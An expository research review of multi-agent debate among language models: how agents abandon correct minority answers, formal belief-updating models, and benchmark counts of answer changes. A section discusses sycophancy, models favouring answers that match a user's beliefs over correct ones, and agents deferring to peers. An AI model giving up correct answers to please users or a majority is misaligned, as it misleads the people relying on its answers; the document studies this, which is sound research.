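# How correct minority answers are lost when language models debate

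## How a debate runs and how a correct answer can be lost in it

Multi-agent debate is a procedure for getting one answer from several agents, each a separate run of a language model. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. It usually picks its words partly by chance, so two runs on the same question can end in different answers. The agents may all use one model or several. They answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and answer again, usually for a few rounds. A vote then decides the group's answer.

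Debate is meant to help an agent correct a calculation error by showing it a peer's working. But an agent with the right answer can also read three peers who share the same wrong answer and switch to it. Whether debate improves on asking each agent once and counting votes depends on the balance between these corrections and losses. To tell whether the peers caused either kind of change, we also need to know what the agents would have done without them.

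### From separate answers to a vote

Much later work follows the version of debate that Du, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which first circulated in 2023. They mostly ran it with three agents on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

In round 0, each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasoning. A script then builds a new prompt for each agent, with the full replies of the others and a request to revise its answer. Du and colleagues tried two wordings of this prompt, and the longer one offers the peers' opinions "as additional advice". The agents revise in parallel, so each sees only what its peers wrote in the previous round. The script can repeat this step with the updated replies. If the agents still disagreed at the end, Du and colleagues took the majority answer.

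Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, define the same step formally. An agent's reply in round t is a sample from its model, given a prompt containing the question, the agent's own reply from round t − 1, and the other agents' replies from that earlier round. The prompt doesn't indicate which replies are correct or how reliable each peer is. The agent has only the number of peers behind each answer and the reasoning they wrote. Because it receives both together, a change of answer does not by itself show which one caused it.

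The wording of the prompt also affects how readily agents give way. Du and colleagues found that they could lengthen or shorten a debate by changing how strongly the prompt encouraged agents to keep their own view. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, stronger encouragement led to slower agreement and better final answers. A flip rate reported with only a model's name may therefore reflect the prompt as well as the model.

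One of the debates printed by Du and colleagues shows the method working as intended. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly counted 595 gems, and the other counted 225. After reading its peer's solution, the mistaken agent found the correct number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and arrived at 560. A round later it gave 595. In another case, three agents answered an arithmetic problem with 236, −214 and 210 and still ended on the correct 160, so debate can produce an answer that no agent began with. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on GSM8K was 85%, against 77% for a single agent, although Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) later found in *Debate or Vote* that voting alone accounts for most such gains. Du and colleagues also found that when agents disagreed about an uncertain biographical fact, they converged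 on one version, which was not always true.

This procedure shares little but its name with the debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for supervising AI. In their version, two agents compete to convince a human judge, who decides the winner.

### Four transitions and the agent on its own

From one round to the next, an agent's answer can stay right, stay wrong, change from right to wrong (a harmful flip), or change from wrong to right (a beneficial flip).

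The wrong-to-wrong group includes both agents that kept their wrong answer and agents that switched to a different wrong answer. These switches don't change how many agents are right, but they can decide a vote. Suppose two of five agents are right and the other three each hold a different wrong answer. The right answer leads with two votes. If the three wrong agents then settle on one of their answers, the right answer loses three to two, even though neither agent that held it has switched. Such switches are common. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran five GPT-4o agents on multiple-choice questions and counted 960 cases in which an agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' choices. In 316 of these cases, both the old and new answers were wrong.

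A correct minority consists of the agents that hold the right answer when some single wrong answer has more supporters. A lone correct agent is therefore not a minority in this sense if the other agents all disagree with each other. Du and colleagues give an example in which three agents answered a multiple-choice question with 18, 1001 and 31, and a round later all three gave the correct answer, 31. With three agents, a correct minority is always one against two. With five, it can be two against three or one against four, but the wrong agents can also be split, as when one correct agent faces two that share a wrong answer and two that each give a different one.

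A correct agent is most likely to abandon its answer when no peer shares it. Wynn and colleagues ran groups of three agents, using various mixtures of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found that harmful flips, from a right answer to a wrong one, became rarer as more peers shared the agent's answer. The size of the effect varied considerably. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers far more often than either of the other models. Question difficulty may explain the correlation, because a right agent that finds itself alone is probably facing a hard question and may be so unsure that it would have changed its answer anyway. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o agents to reconsider disputed questions without seeing any peer's answer, the agents changed 37% of their answers.

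### What flips do to accuracy

Let p be the share of agents that are right at round 0. Let h be the share of those right agents that flip to a wrong answer, and b the share of the initially wrong agents that flip to the right one. After the round the share of right agents is p(1 − h) + (1 − p)b. Subtract p, and the change in mean accuracy is

(1 − p)b − ph.

Accuracy stays the same when b/h = p/(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that are right, b is the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, and h is the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. At p = 0.8 that ratio is 4, so accuracy falls unless b is at least four times h. For example, if 80 of 100 agents are right, with h at 10% and b at 30%, eight agents switch from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Accuracy drops from 80% to 78%, even though b is three times h.

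The counts, eight against six, give the effect on accuracy, while the rates describe how agents behave once they are right or wrong. An accurate group can have more harmful flips than helpful ones even when peers don't mislead more easily than they correct, because it has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. If every agent in the group of 100 had the same 10% chance of changing its answer, the group would on average lose eight right answers and gain only two, even if every wrong agent that changed its answer switched to the right one.

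The break-even ratio also varies widely between models and tasks. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini working alone scored 93.2% on GSM8K, which puts the ratio at nearly 14. Mistral-7B scored 34.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, so it would break even with a beneficial rate about half the harmful rate. Debate could therefore raise one model's accuracy and lower another's even if their flip rates were identical.

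Counts and rates also disagree in Hao and colleagues' data, but in the opposite direction. Of the agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 1,466 were right at round 0 and 1,811 were wrong. After seeing the peers' choices, 295 of the right agents (20.1%) adopted a wrong peer answer, and 349 of the wrong agents (19.3%) adopted the right one. The rate of harm was slightly higher than the rate of correction, but because more of these agents began wrong than right, there was still a net gain of 54 right answers, or 1.6 percentage points.

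Agents can have a low b without being stubborn, because an agent can copy the right answer only if a peer has it, and 49.2% of the 1,811 wrong agents had no correct peer. A low h is not good in itself, since an agent that never changes its answer has h = 0 but also b = 0, and gains nothing from debate. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) uses Willis's 1965 distinction between independence, judging each peer's claim on its merits, and anticonformity, refusing to change one's answer. Either can lower h, but anticonformity also lowers b.

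### Five agents, one round

For example, five agents have to work out 4 + 6 × 8. Agents A and B multiply first and get 52, the right answer. Agents C, D and E work from left to right and get 80. A and B form a correct minority, p is 0.4, and a vote at round 0 returns 80 by three to two.

Now each agent reads the other four replies. A sees one reply that agrees with its own and three that don't, and switches to 80. B keeps 52, and the other three keep 80. One of the two right agents switched to the wrong answer, so h = 1/2. None of the three wrong agents switched to the right answer, so b = 0. The formula gives 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2, so mean accuracy drops from 40% to 20%. The vote now returns 80 by four to one.

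The group's answer was wrong both before and after the exchange, so the votes alone show no damage. But the group has lost its chance of recovering. No other agent now agrees with B, and in another round C, D and E would each read three replies of 80 and one of 52, where before they read two of each. The table compares this outcome with three others that could follow from the same start.

| What happens in round 1 | h | b | Mean accuracy | Vote after the round |
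|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives way; the others hold | 1/2 | 0 | 40% → 20% | 80 wins, 4 to 1 |
| A gives way; C corrects itself | 1/2 | 1/3 | 40% → 40% | 80 wins, 3 to 2 |
| A gives way; C and D correct themselves | 1/2 | 2/3 | 40% → 60% | 52 wins, 3 to 2 |
| A and B hold; C corrects itself | 0 | 1/3 | 40% → 60% | 52 wins, 3 to 2 |

If A and B both keep their correct answers, the group needs only one correction to change the vote. Once A switches to a wrong answer, it needs two. In the second row, two agents changed their answers but the accuracy and the vote stayed the same, so totals can reveal little about how individual answers changed.

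A correct minority loses a plain vote at round 0, before any debate, so a harmful flip within it cannot make the group's verdict worse than that vote. It can only stop the debate from correcting the verdict. The verdict gets worse when the correct answer was ahead at round 0. If three agents had started with the correct answer, 52, and two with 80, one harmful flip with no correction to offset it would have changed the verdict to 80.

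### Why giving way can be sensible

A harmful flip can be a reasonable decision, because an agent does not know that it is right, and a majority against it is evidence that it is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and each of five agents is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. An agent in a minority of two should give its own answer a 30% chance of being right, and an agent alone against four should give it about 7%. Under these assumptions, an agent that switches to the majority's answer will sometimes lose a correct one, but it will be right more often than an agent that keeps its answer.

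Choi and colleagues prove a more general version of the point about majorities. They take N agents whose answers are independent draws from the same distribution over K options, and write Δ for the gap in probability between the right answer and the runner-up. When N is greater than K/Δ², a vote picks the right answer with probability at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²),

which approaches 1 as the group grows. The right answer need not have a probability above one half, so long as it is the most probable option. This particular bound concerns large groups (with four options and a gap of 0.2 it requires more than 100 agents), and Choi and colleagues derive a separate result for small ones.

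Copies of a single model can fail to meet the condition that the right answer be the most probable one. On a question where the model tends to give a particular wrong answer, adding copies makes that answer more likely to win. The agents answered without seeing one another's answers, but they share the training that produced the error, so four peers who repeat it provide little more information than one. If they provide no more than one, the lone agent in the example above is in effect weighing one answer against one. Its chance of being right is then 50% rather than 7%, and it has no reason to change its answer.

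Real agents can be far from independent, as Hao and colleagues' results show. A single GPT-4o instance correctly answered 75.1% of 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and a vote among five instances reached 76.2%. If the five had erred independently, with the same chance of error on every question, a majority would have been right about 90% of the time. All five gave the same answer on 3,852 of the questions. Hao and colleagues had set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the chance variation between runs, so these instances were more alike than copies of a model usually are. Independence also depends on the task. Arithmetic slips are more random, and in Du and colleagues' arithmetic test, a vote among three GPT-3.5 agents raised accuracy from 67% to 75%. That is about the gain independent errors would give, though each figure has a standard error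 of about four percentage points.

When three peers give the same wrong answer, an agent in a debate cannot tell from the answers alone whether they made separate mistakes or all made the same one. Checking their reasoning can help.

### Sycophancy, and whether it extends to peers

Sycophancy could also explain harmful flips, independently of any evidence. It is a language model's tendency to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs over the correct one. Many researchers link it to training in which people compare pairs of replies and developers adjust the model towards the kind people preferred. The best-known method of this type is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

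Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined which replies people prefer in such comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They used 23 features to describe pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset, then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people had chosen. The model was right on 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it, about as good as a large preference model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people favoured the reply that matched the user's beliefs.

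The hypothesis is that a model trained in this way learns a general habit of deferring, to peers as well as to users. Du and colleagues remarked that their agents were "agreeable" and suggested instruction tuning or RLHF as a possible cause. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism, in which training rewards cooperative behaviour, including deference to whatever is in the context, and the model then defers to a group's opinion too. It also distinguishes conformity to a group from sycophancy towards a user. Wynn and colleagues also treat whether deference to users extends to other agents as a question for experiment.

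There are reasons to doubt both ends of this chain. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through the training of open models and found that it was largely present after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example replies. Preference training often added little or nothing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the replies people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Both results concern users. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) argues against extending the explanation from users to peers, because preference data reward a model for pleasing the person it is answering, not a third party such as a peer agent.

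That objection is strong when the model can tell the user from its peers, but the standard debate prompt blurs the difference. In Du and colleagues' procedure, the user sends the peers' answers in a message, recommends them as advice and asks for an updated answer. An agent that then drops a correct answer may be deferring to its peers or to the user, or it may only have weighed three answers against one.

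## Mathematical models of debate as belief updating

An agent that treats its peers' answers only as evidence can give up a correct answer even if it has no tendency to please. Two mathematical models describe debate this way. In Choi and colleagues' model, each agent keeps a running count of the answers it has read, and its chance of being right stays the same on average from round to round. In Estornell and Liu's model, from *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), agents use all the replies to infer what the question is about, and a large enough group of similar replies determines the result.

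### Beliefs as counts

Choi and colleagues suppose that a question has K possible answers and that each agent holds a positive number for each one, a kind of tally. Write α₁ for the number on the right answer and S for the sum of all K numbers. To answer, the agent first draws a list of K probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about probabilities that must add up to one. Its tallies are the parameters of that distribution. It then picks an answer using the probabilities it drew. Averaged over the first draw, its chance of picking the right answer is simply

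p = α₁/S,

which Choi and colleagues call the agent's belief in the right answer.

S determines how easily the belief moves. An agent with tallies of 2 and 3 and one with tallies of 200 and 300 are both right 40% of the time, but five new answers can move the first agent's belief a long way and the second's hardly at all.

After each round, the agent adds one to the matching tally for its own latest answer and for the latest answer of each agent whose replies it can see. If five agents all see one another and two of them are right, tallies of (2, 3) become (4, 6).

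Agents in the Dirichlet model correctly apply Bayesian updating to how often the group gives each answer, but not to which answer is true. With independent peers who are each right 70% of the time, as in the earlier example, an agent estimating which answer is true would adopt the majority answer. An agent in the Dirichlet model only becomes more likely to give an answer as more of its peers give it.

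### Why the average stays constant

Suppose an agent sees N answers, of which c are right. Its new belief is

(α₁ + c)/(S + N) = (pS + c)/(S + N).

Before the neighbours answer, the expected value of c is the sum of their beliefs. If those beliefs average p, that sum is pN, and the expected new belief is (pS + pN)/(S + N), which equals p. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value.

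The proof therefore needs one condition, that the mean belief among an agent's neighbours equals the agent's own. Identical agents that all see one another's answers satisfy it at every round, because they start with the same tallies and add the same answers. A single agent that rereads only its own last answer satisfies it too. So in this model, thinking again alone doesn't help on average either, although the agent will often change its answer because it draws a new one each time.

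The condition can fail when agents see only some of their peers. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, each starting with a tally of (1, 1), where only the agent at one end answers correctly. That agent sees its own answer and the middle agent's, so its belief in the correct answer stays at 1/2. The middle agent sees all three answers and moves to 2/5, and the agent at the far end moves to 1/4. The three beliefs now average about 0.38, below the middle agent's 0.40, so the middle agent's belief should fall slightly in the next round.

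An individual agent's belief also stops being a martingale when agents start with different beliefs, which is the more natural way to model a correct minority. Choi and colleagues show that the pooled belief of the group is still a martingale if all the agents see one another and their tallies have the same total. Individual agents then move towards the group's average. For example, suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and four others are right 20% of the time, and each agent's tally adds up to five. After one exchange, the better agent's expected belief in the correct answer falls from 0.90 to 0.62, while that of each of the others rises from 0.20 to 0.27. The group's average stays at 0.34 even though the one agent that was usually right has become much less accurate.

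The theorem also requires a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list and that its quality is a matter of degree, so the proof doesn't apply. Debate could therefore still improve creative work, but the proof's limits aren't evidence that it does.

### What a constant average allows on one question

In a Pólya urn, the share of correct answers on a single question can change a lot while its average stays the same. Choi and colleagues describe this classical scheme as closely related to their result. Suppose the whole group shares an urn with two correct balls and three wrong ones, like the answers of agents A to E in the arithmetic example. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same kind. After the first draw, the share of correct balls is 3/6 with probability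 0.4 and 2/6 with probability 0.6, so the average is still 0.4.

Over many draws, the share of correct balls settles at a different value in each run. The limiting share x follows the Beta(2,3) distribution, with density 12x(1 − x)² and mean 0.4. A correct minority of two in five would therefore become a majority with probability 5/16, or about 31%. By symmetry, a correct majority of three in five would be lost just as often. Early draws matter most. The first can raise the share by ten percentage points, while the draw that brings the total to 100 balls changes it by less than one.

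This urn simplifies the paper's model, in which all the agents answer at once and add the whole batch of answers to their tallies before anyone answers again. In that model, the agents' starting tallies also don't have to match their first answers. With five identical agents and a starting tally of (2, 3), adding answers in batches keeps the mean at 0.4 but reduces the standard deviation from 0.20 to about 0.17.

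The theorem concerns an agent's chance of being right, whereas a debate usually returns the result of a vote. Suppose five identical agents choose between two answers, each with tallies of 3.5 for the right one and 1.5 for the wrong one. Each agent is right with probability 0.7, and a vote at round 0 is right 83.7% of the time. After one exchange, each agent is still right 70% of the time on average, but the vote is right only 81.3% of the time. Because the agents have all read the same five answers, they now tend to be wrong together, and voting cancels fewer of their errors. If each agent instead starts with a 0.3 chance of being right, the vote's accuracy rises from 16.3% to 18.7%.

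The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that debate fails to improve the group's verdict. In the last example, which is within the model, debate beats a majority vote in expectation, though only slightly and on a question that the group usually gets wrong. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, nevertheless describe the theorem as a proof that this cannot happen. Choi and colleagues base their conclusion that voting does "essentially all the work" on their benchmark results as well as on the theorem.

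### Accuracy by round

To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues averaged the accuracy of five agents at each round of debate on seven tasks, before any vote. They describe the curves as "essentially flat". The table gives their figures for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and the model's score when it answers alone.

| Task | Alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
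|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetics | 81.4% | 54.0% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Formal Logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 42.5% | 41.6% | 40.5% |
| Professional Medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 82.3% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
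| HH-RLHF (choosing the better reply) | 47.7% | 46.1% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 45.6% | 45.6% |

Accuracy barely changes after round 1 in four of the seven rows, but on Formal Logic it falls in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. Under a martingale, the share of right agents on a single question can rise or fall by chance, but these movements should mostly cancel over 126 questions. If that share typically moved by 30 points in either direction, chance would shift the average by roughly 3 points, whereas the actual fall was 9. Formal Logic had the largest fall among Qwen's tasks, so the comparison needs some allowance for selecting the worst case, but its accuracy is still hard to describe as flat.

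The curves may also miss the most important step, the first exchange of answers. The appendix that lists these figures doesn't define round 1, but elsewhere in the paper Choi and colleagues number the first independent answers as round 0 and have agents read their peers' answers from round 1 onwards. If the appendix uses the same numbering, every curve starts after the first exchange and omits its effect.

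It may have had a large effect on the two calculation tasks. Qwen alone scored 81.4% on Arithmetics, a set of 100 sums, against 54.0% at round 1. A vote over the round 0 answers got 99 of those sums right, which would be very unlikely if only about half the individual answers had been right. Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, also scored higher alone (73.2%) than at round 1 (63.4%). On GSM8K, Qwen's round 1 score is about ten points below its score alone, and Llama's is about eight points below. Qwen has no comparable drop on the multiple-choice tasks, and Llama's round 1 score on CommonsenseQA is four points above its score alone.

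Wrong peers may not explain the whole drop. Choi and colleagues warn that how a final answer is extracted from a reply can change scores enough to reverse a conclusion. They also capped replies at 512 tokens (word fragments), so an agent responding to several worked solutions might run out of room. It might also put its answer where the extraction script can't find it. Separating these causes would require the round 0 answers and the text of the replies.

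Choi and colleagues also ran a more direct test on Formal Logic. They took the agents' average accuracy at one round, ran the next round five times from that point, and compared the average accuracy of those runs with the starting average. Across three rounds with each model, the two averages differed by at most 2.3 points. This result supports the theorem, including for the first exchange. But agents in this test saw only some of their peers, and the theorem's condition can fail in that arrangement. The starting accuracies are also puzzling. Qwen started at 36.3% and Llama at 45.1%, but alone they scored 49.1% and 37.9% on the same questions.

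Even perfectly flat average accuracy would be weak evidence for the Dirichlet model. If every group moved to whichever answer was most common at the start, accuracy would rise on easy questions and fall on hard ones, and these changes could cancel out. Accuracy also stays flat when a group's members already agree. A better test would estimate each question's difficulty from separate runs, then check whether accuracy holds steady both on questions that agents usually get right and on those they usually get wrong.

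### Replies as evidence about a concept

Estornell and Liu's model describes this movement to the most common view. It starts from an idea that other researchers had used to explain how language models learn from examples in a prompt. In this account, every piece of text comes from a latent concept, the unstated idea that the words express. An agent infers which concept a question came from and writes its answer from that concept. In a debate, the agent also uses its peers' replies as clues to the concept.

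Write θ for a concept. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent gives a particular new reply is proportional to

Σ_θ P(new reply | θ) · P(question | θ) · P(θ) · Π_j P(reply j | θ).

The first three factors describe how the agent would answer alone. The last is a product with one factor for each reply from the previous round, and Estornell and Liu call it the skew that the other agents cause. The formula assumes that once the agent has settled on a concept, neither the question nor the peers' words affect its reply. It also treats the replies as independent evidence, which is doubtful for copies of one language model, especially after round 1, when they have all read the same messages.

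Suppose an agent is asked for 4 + 6 × 8 and considers two concepts, multiplying first, which gives 52, and working from left to right, which gives 80. After reading the question, it gives the first concept an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1. If it thinks each answer is three times as likely under the concept that produces it, each reply of 52 multiplies those odds by 3 and each reply of 80 divides them by 3. Two replies of 52 and three of 80 change the odds to 4 × 3²/3³, or 4 to 3, so the agent still favours the right concept, with a probability of 57%. With one reply of 52 and four of 80, that probability falls to 13%.

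Estornell and Liu prove three results from this formula:

- With identical agents, the probability that their most likely concept stays the same from one round to the next approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. So many replies point to one concept that all the agents infer it, and their new replies then point back to it.
- If m replies have the same most likely concept, then as m grows the agent's next reply depends on that concept alone. Each further reply multiplies the odds against the alternatives, so replies pointing elsewhere, and even the question itself, stop mattering.
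- If m agents share a misconception, expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as m rises. A misconception here means a wrong concept that seems to an agent to fit better than the true one on more than half of the questions that the true concept generates.

The first two results are limits, and they give no rate for groups of three or five. The proof of the second keeps the number of opposing replies fixed while m grows, so it describes an ever larger block against a few dissenters. The results don't show that conformity is harmful in itself, since the same pull spreads the correct answer when the largest block is right. In Estornell and Liu's experiments, six GPT-3.5 agents reached 88% on arithmetic questions after ten rounds of debate, compared with 53% for the model alone.

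One experiment tested how strongly agents follow the most common answer. Language models wrote sets of 11 replies, in which m replies argued for a chosen target answer and the rest for a different one. Any model that failed to argue for its assigned answer was re-prompted. Models including GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B then read each set and gave their own answers, which matched the target more often as m rose. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the target was always "Yes" or option A, which was sometimes correct, so those results mix helpful and harmful agreement. On arithmetic, the target was the correct answer minus 30, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was a false answer. The models therefore made more errors on these two tasks as m rose.

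This confirms that numbers matter, but the Dirichlet model also implies that the chance of giving the target answer rises with m. The shape of the curve could distinguish the two models. In the Dirichlet model, the chance rises in a straight line as the target answer's share of the replies grows, while two competing concepts produce an S-shaped curve that changes sharply near the point where the evidence balances. Estornell and Liu conclude from the experiment that the chance rises with m and that showing agents only the five most varied replies weakens the effect, but neither conclusion depends on the shape of the curve.

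Their second piece of evidence is that, on three of their four benchmarks, debate improved accuracy less when the round 0 replies were more alike. That fits the theory, but groups that agree from the start may also have fewer mistakes left to correct.

### What the models imply for a correct minority

In the Dirichlet model with identical agents, a minority is correct by luck, because the agents that drew the right answer have no stronger belief in it than the others do. After the exchange all agents have the same tallies, so those that were right and those that were wrong are equally likely to be right in the next round. In the notation used earlier, the beneficial rate b equals 1 − h, where h is the harmful rate.

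Whether a correct minority then grows or shrinks depends on how likely the agents were to be right in the first place. Suppose each of five agents starts with tallies that add up to five, and two of them answer correctly. If each had a 0.7 chance of being right, the new belief is (3.5 + 2)/10, or 0.55, and the expected share of right agents rises from 40% to 55%. If each had a 0.3 chance, the expected share falls to 35%. The 40% at round 0 was below the first group's expected share and above the second's, so in both cases the share is expected to move partway back. This is consistent with the theorem, which averages over all the answers the group might have given at round 0.

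Group size matters more in the latent-concept model than in the Dirichlet model, even when the ratio of right to wrong replies is fixed. For example, agents might start with 80% on the right answer or the right concept and see two right replies for every three wrong ones. With five agents, the two models nearly agree: the Dirichlet belief falls to 60%, if its starting tallies add up to five, and the weight on the right concept falls to 57%. With 25 agents, ten right and fifteen wrong, the Dirichlet belief falls to 47%, and adding more agents at the same ratio can never push it below 40%. The weight on the right concept falls below 2%, because it depends on how many more wrong replies there are than right ones, and that difference has grown from one to five.

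Adding agents in the same proportions leaves a correct minority with a real chance in one model and almost none in the other. With three to six agents, as in most debates, the difference is much smaller and depends heavily on how much weight an agent gives each reply.

Models with latent concepts can also favor debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, debate over latent concepts is more likely to reach the right answer than a vote at round 0, with interaction amplifying initial correctness. The paper calls this result and the martingale result "seemingly opposing", but both can hold because they start from different assumptions about how an agent uses what it reads.

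*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) borrows from physics to model the group's opinion, with a separate parameter for how strongly agents conform. Neither of the other models has this kind of conformity parameter. The model predicts that the group will shift abruptly to a collective bias once conformity passes a threshold, which depends on the agents' initial bias and on noise, such as randomness in their word choice.

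### Arguments of unequal quality

In the Dirichlet model, every reply adds exactly one to a tally, whether it contains a careful proof or a bare guess. A sound argument therefore can't persuade better than an unsound one, which is how debate is supposed to work. The martingale result follows from this assumption. It describes agents that count answers and ignore the reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning has no effect.

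A difference in persuasive power can be modeled by having each correct reply add w to the tally instead of 1. The expected belief in the right answer rises if w is greater than 1 and falls if it is less. In a group with two correct agents and three wrong ones, the correct side adds more to the tallies than the wrong side once w exceeds 1.5. Choi and colleagues made the expected belief drift upward artificially by locking in correct answers, which requires knowing which answers are correct.

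Zhu and colleagues obtain a similar drift by weighting each answer by the agent's stated confidence. This works only if agents state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and they note that language models often express high confidence when they are wrong. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead adds a "private critique" to the Dirichlet model, in which the agent judges the content of the debate for itself as well as counting answers. Its proof of improvement assumes that training has made this critique favour the right answer. If the critique favoured fluent but mistaken arguments, the same mathematics would imply that agents move away from the right answer.

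The latent-concept model can take more account of arguments, since the probability of a reply under each concept can depend on everything in its text. A clear derivation of 52 might be far more likely under the correct concept than a bare "52", and so carry more weight. But the theorems do not give correct replies this advantage. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same formula to show that diverse replies can strengthen a correct hypothesis and that correlated replies can entrench a shared mistake.

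Both models also treat an agent's own last answer like any other reply. The prompt that Choi and colleagues used labels that answer as the agent's "most recent opinion", so an agent might keep the answer because it is its own. An agent might also drop its answer to please the user. Neither model includes a term for either tendency.

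## Counting answer changes in ordinary debates

Both models of debate predict how often agents change their answers and in which direction. Researchers can check these predictions directly by running ordinary debates, without planting any answers, and recording each agent's answer before and after it reads its peers' responses. Several research groups have done this, and their counts differ on whether debate loses more right answers than it recovers.

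In *Minority Sentinel*, He (2026) examined debates among three different models on six benchmarks. When the models disagreed, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. Recovering the right answer in every case where the minority had it would have raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

### Ten groups of three small models

Wynn and colleagues tested every group of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with repeats allowed, which makes ten line-ups. Each line-up answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with five random seeds, and debated for two rounds using the prompt from Du and colleagues. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a majority vote before and after the debate.

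| Line-up | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
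| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

The vote was less accurate after debate in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of these differences are small compared with the standard errors, which reach almost four points. The line-ups also share the same three models, so the ten drops on CommonsenseQA are weaker evidence than drops in ten separate experiments would be. Accuracy fell most clearly in the four line-ups without GPT-4o-mini, by 4 to 8 points on CommonsenseQA and by 4 to 12 on MMLU. In the three line-ups with at least two GPT-4o-mini agents, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points.

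Accuracy fell most, from 40.0% to 28.0%, when one Llama agent debated two Mistral agents on MMLU. It rose most, from 57.8% to 63.4%, on the same benchmark in a group with one agent each of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral. This gain may be overstated, because the group started eight points below one GPT-4o-mini agent with two Mistral agents, even though Llama does better than Mistral on MMLU. The starting score may have been low by chance or because of how the script handled three-way ties. Even after the gain, the group was 19 points below GPT-4o-mini working alone.

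A single strong agent sometimes persuaded its peers. In a group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llamas, the group's score on GSM8K rose from 88.4% to 92.8% after debate, about the score of GPT-4o-mini alone. With two Mistrals as peers instead, the group's score fell from 90.2% to 87.8%.

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents. Most agents that began wrong stayed wrong. In both the first and second rounds, more agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The results are shown in charts, without exact rates.

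Part of the imbalance may arise because accurate groups have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. But this can't explain the result for the three Mistral agents on MMLU, whose vote fell from 33.6% to 24.4% accuracy even though they started with far more wrong answers than right ones. If their average accuracy fell too, the share of right answers that became wrong must have been at least about double the share of wrong answers that became right. The final score is also close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the script may have failed to find some of the answers in Mistral's replies.

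### Counts in which corrections win

Hao and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly more corrections than harmful flips in their main result with GPT-4o. They repeated the count for eight combinations of model and benchmark, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. Harmful flips did not outnumber corrections in any of the eight, but the researchers could rule out an even split only for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro.

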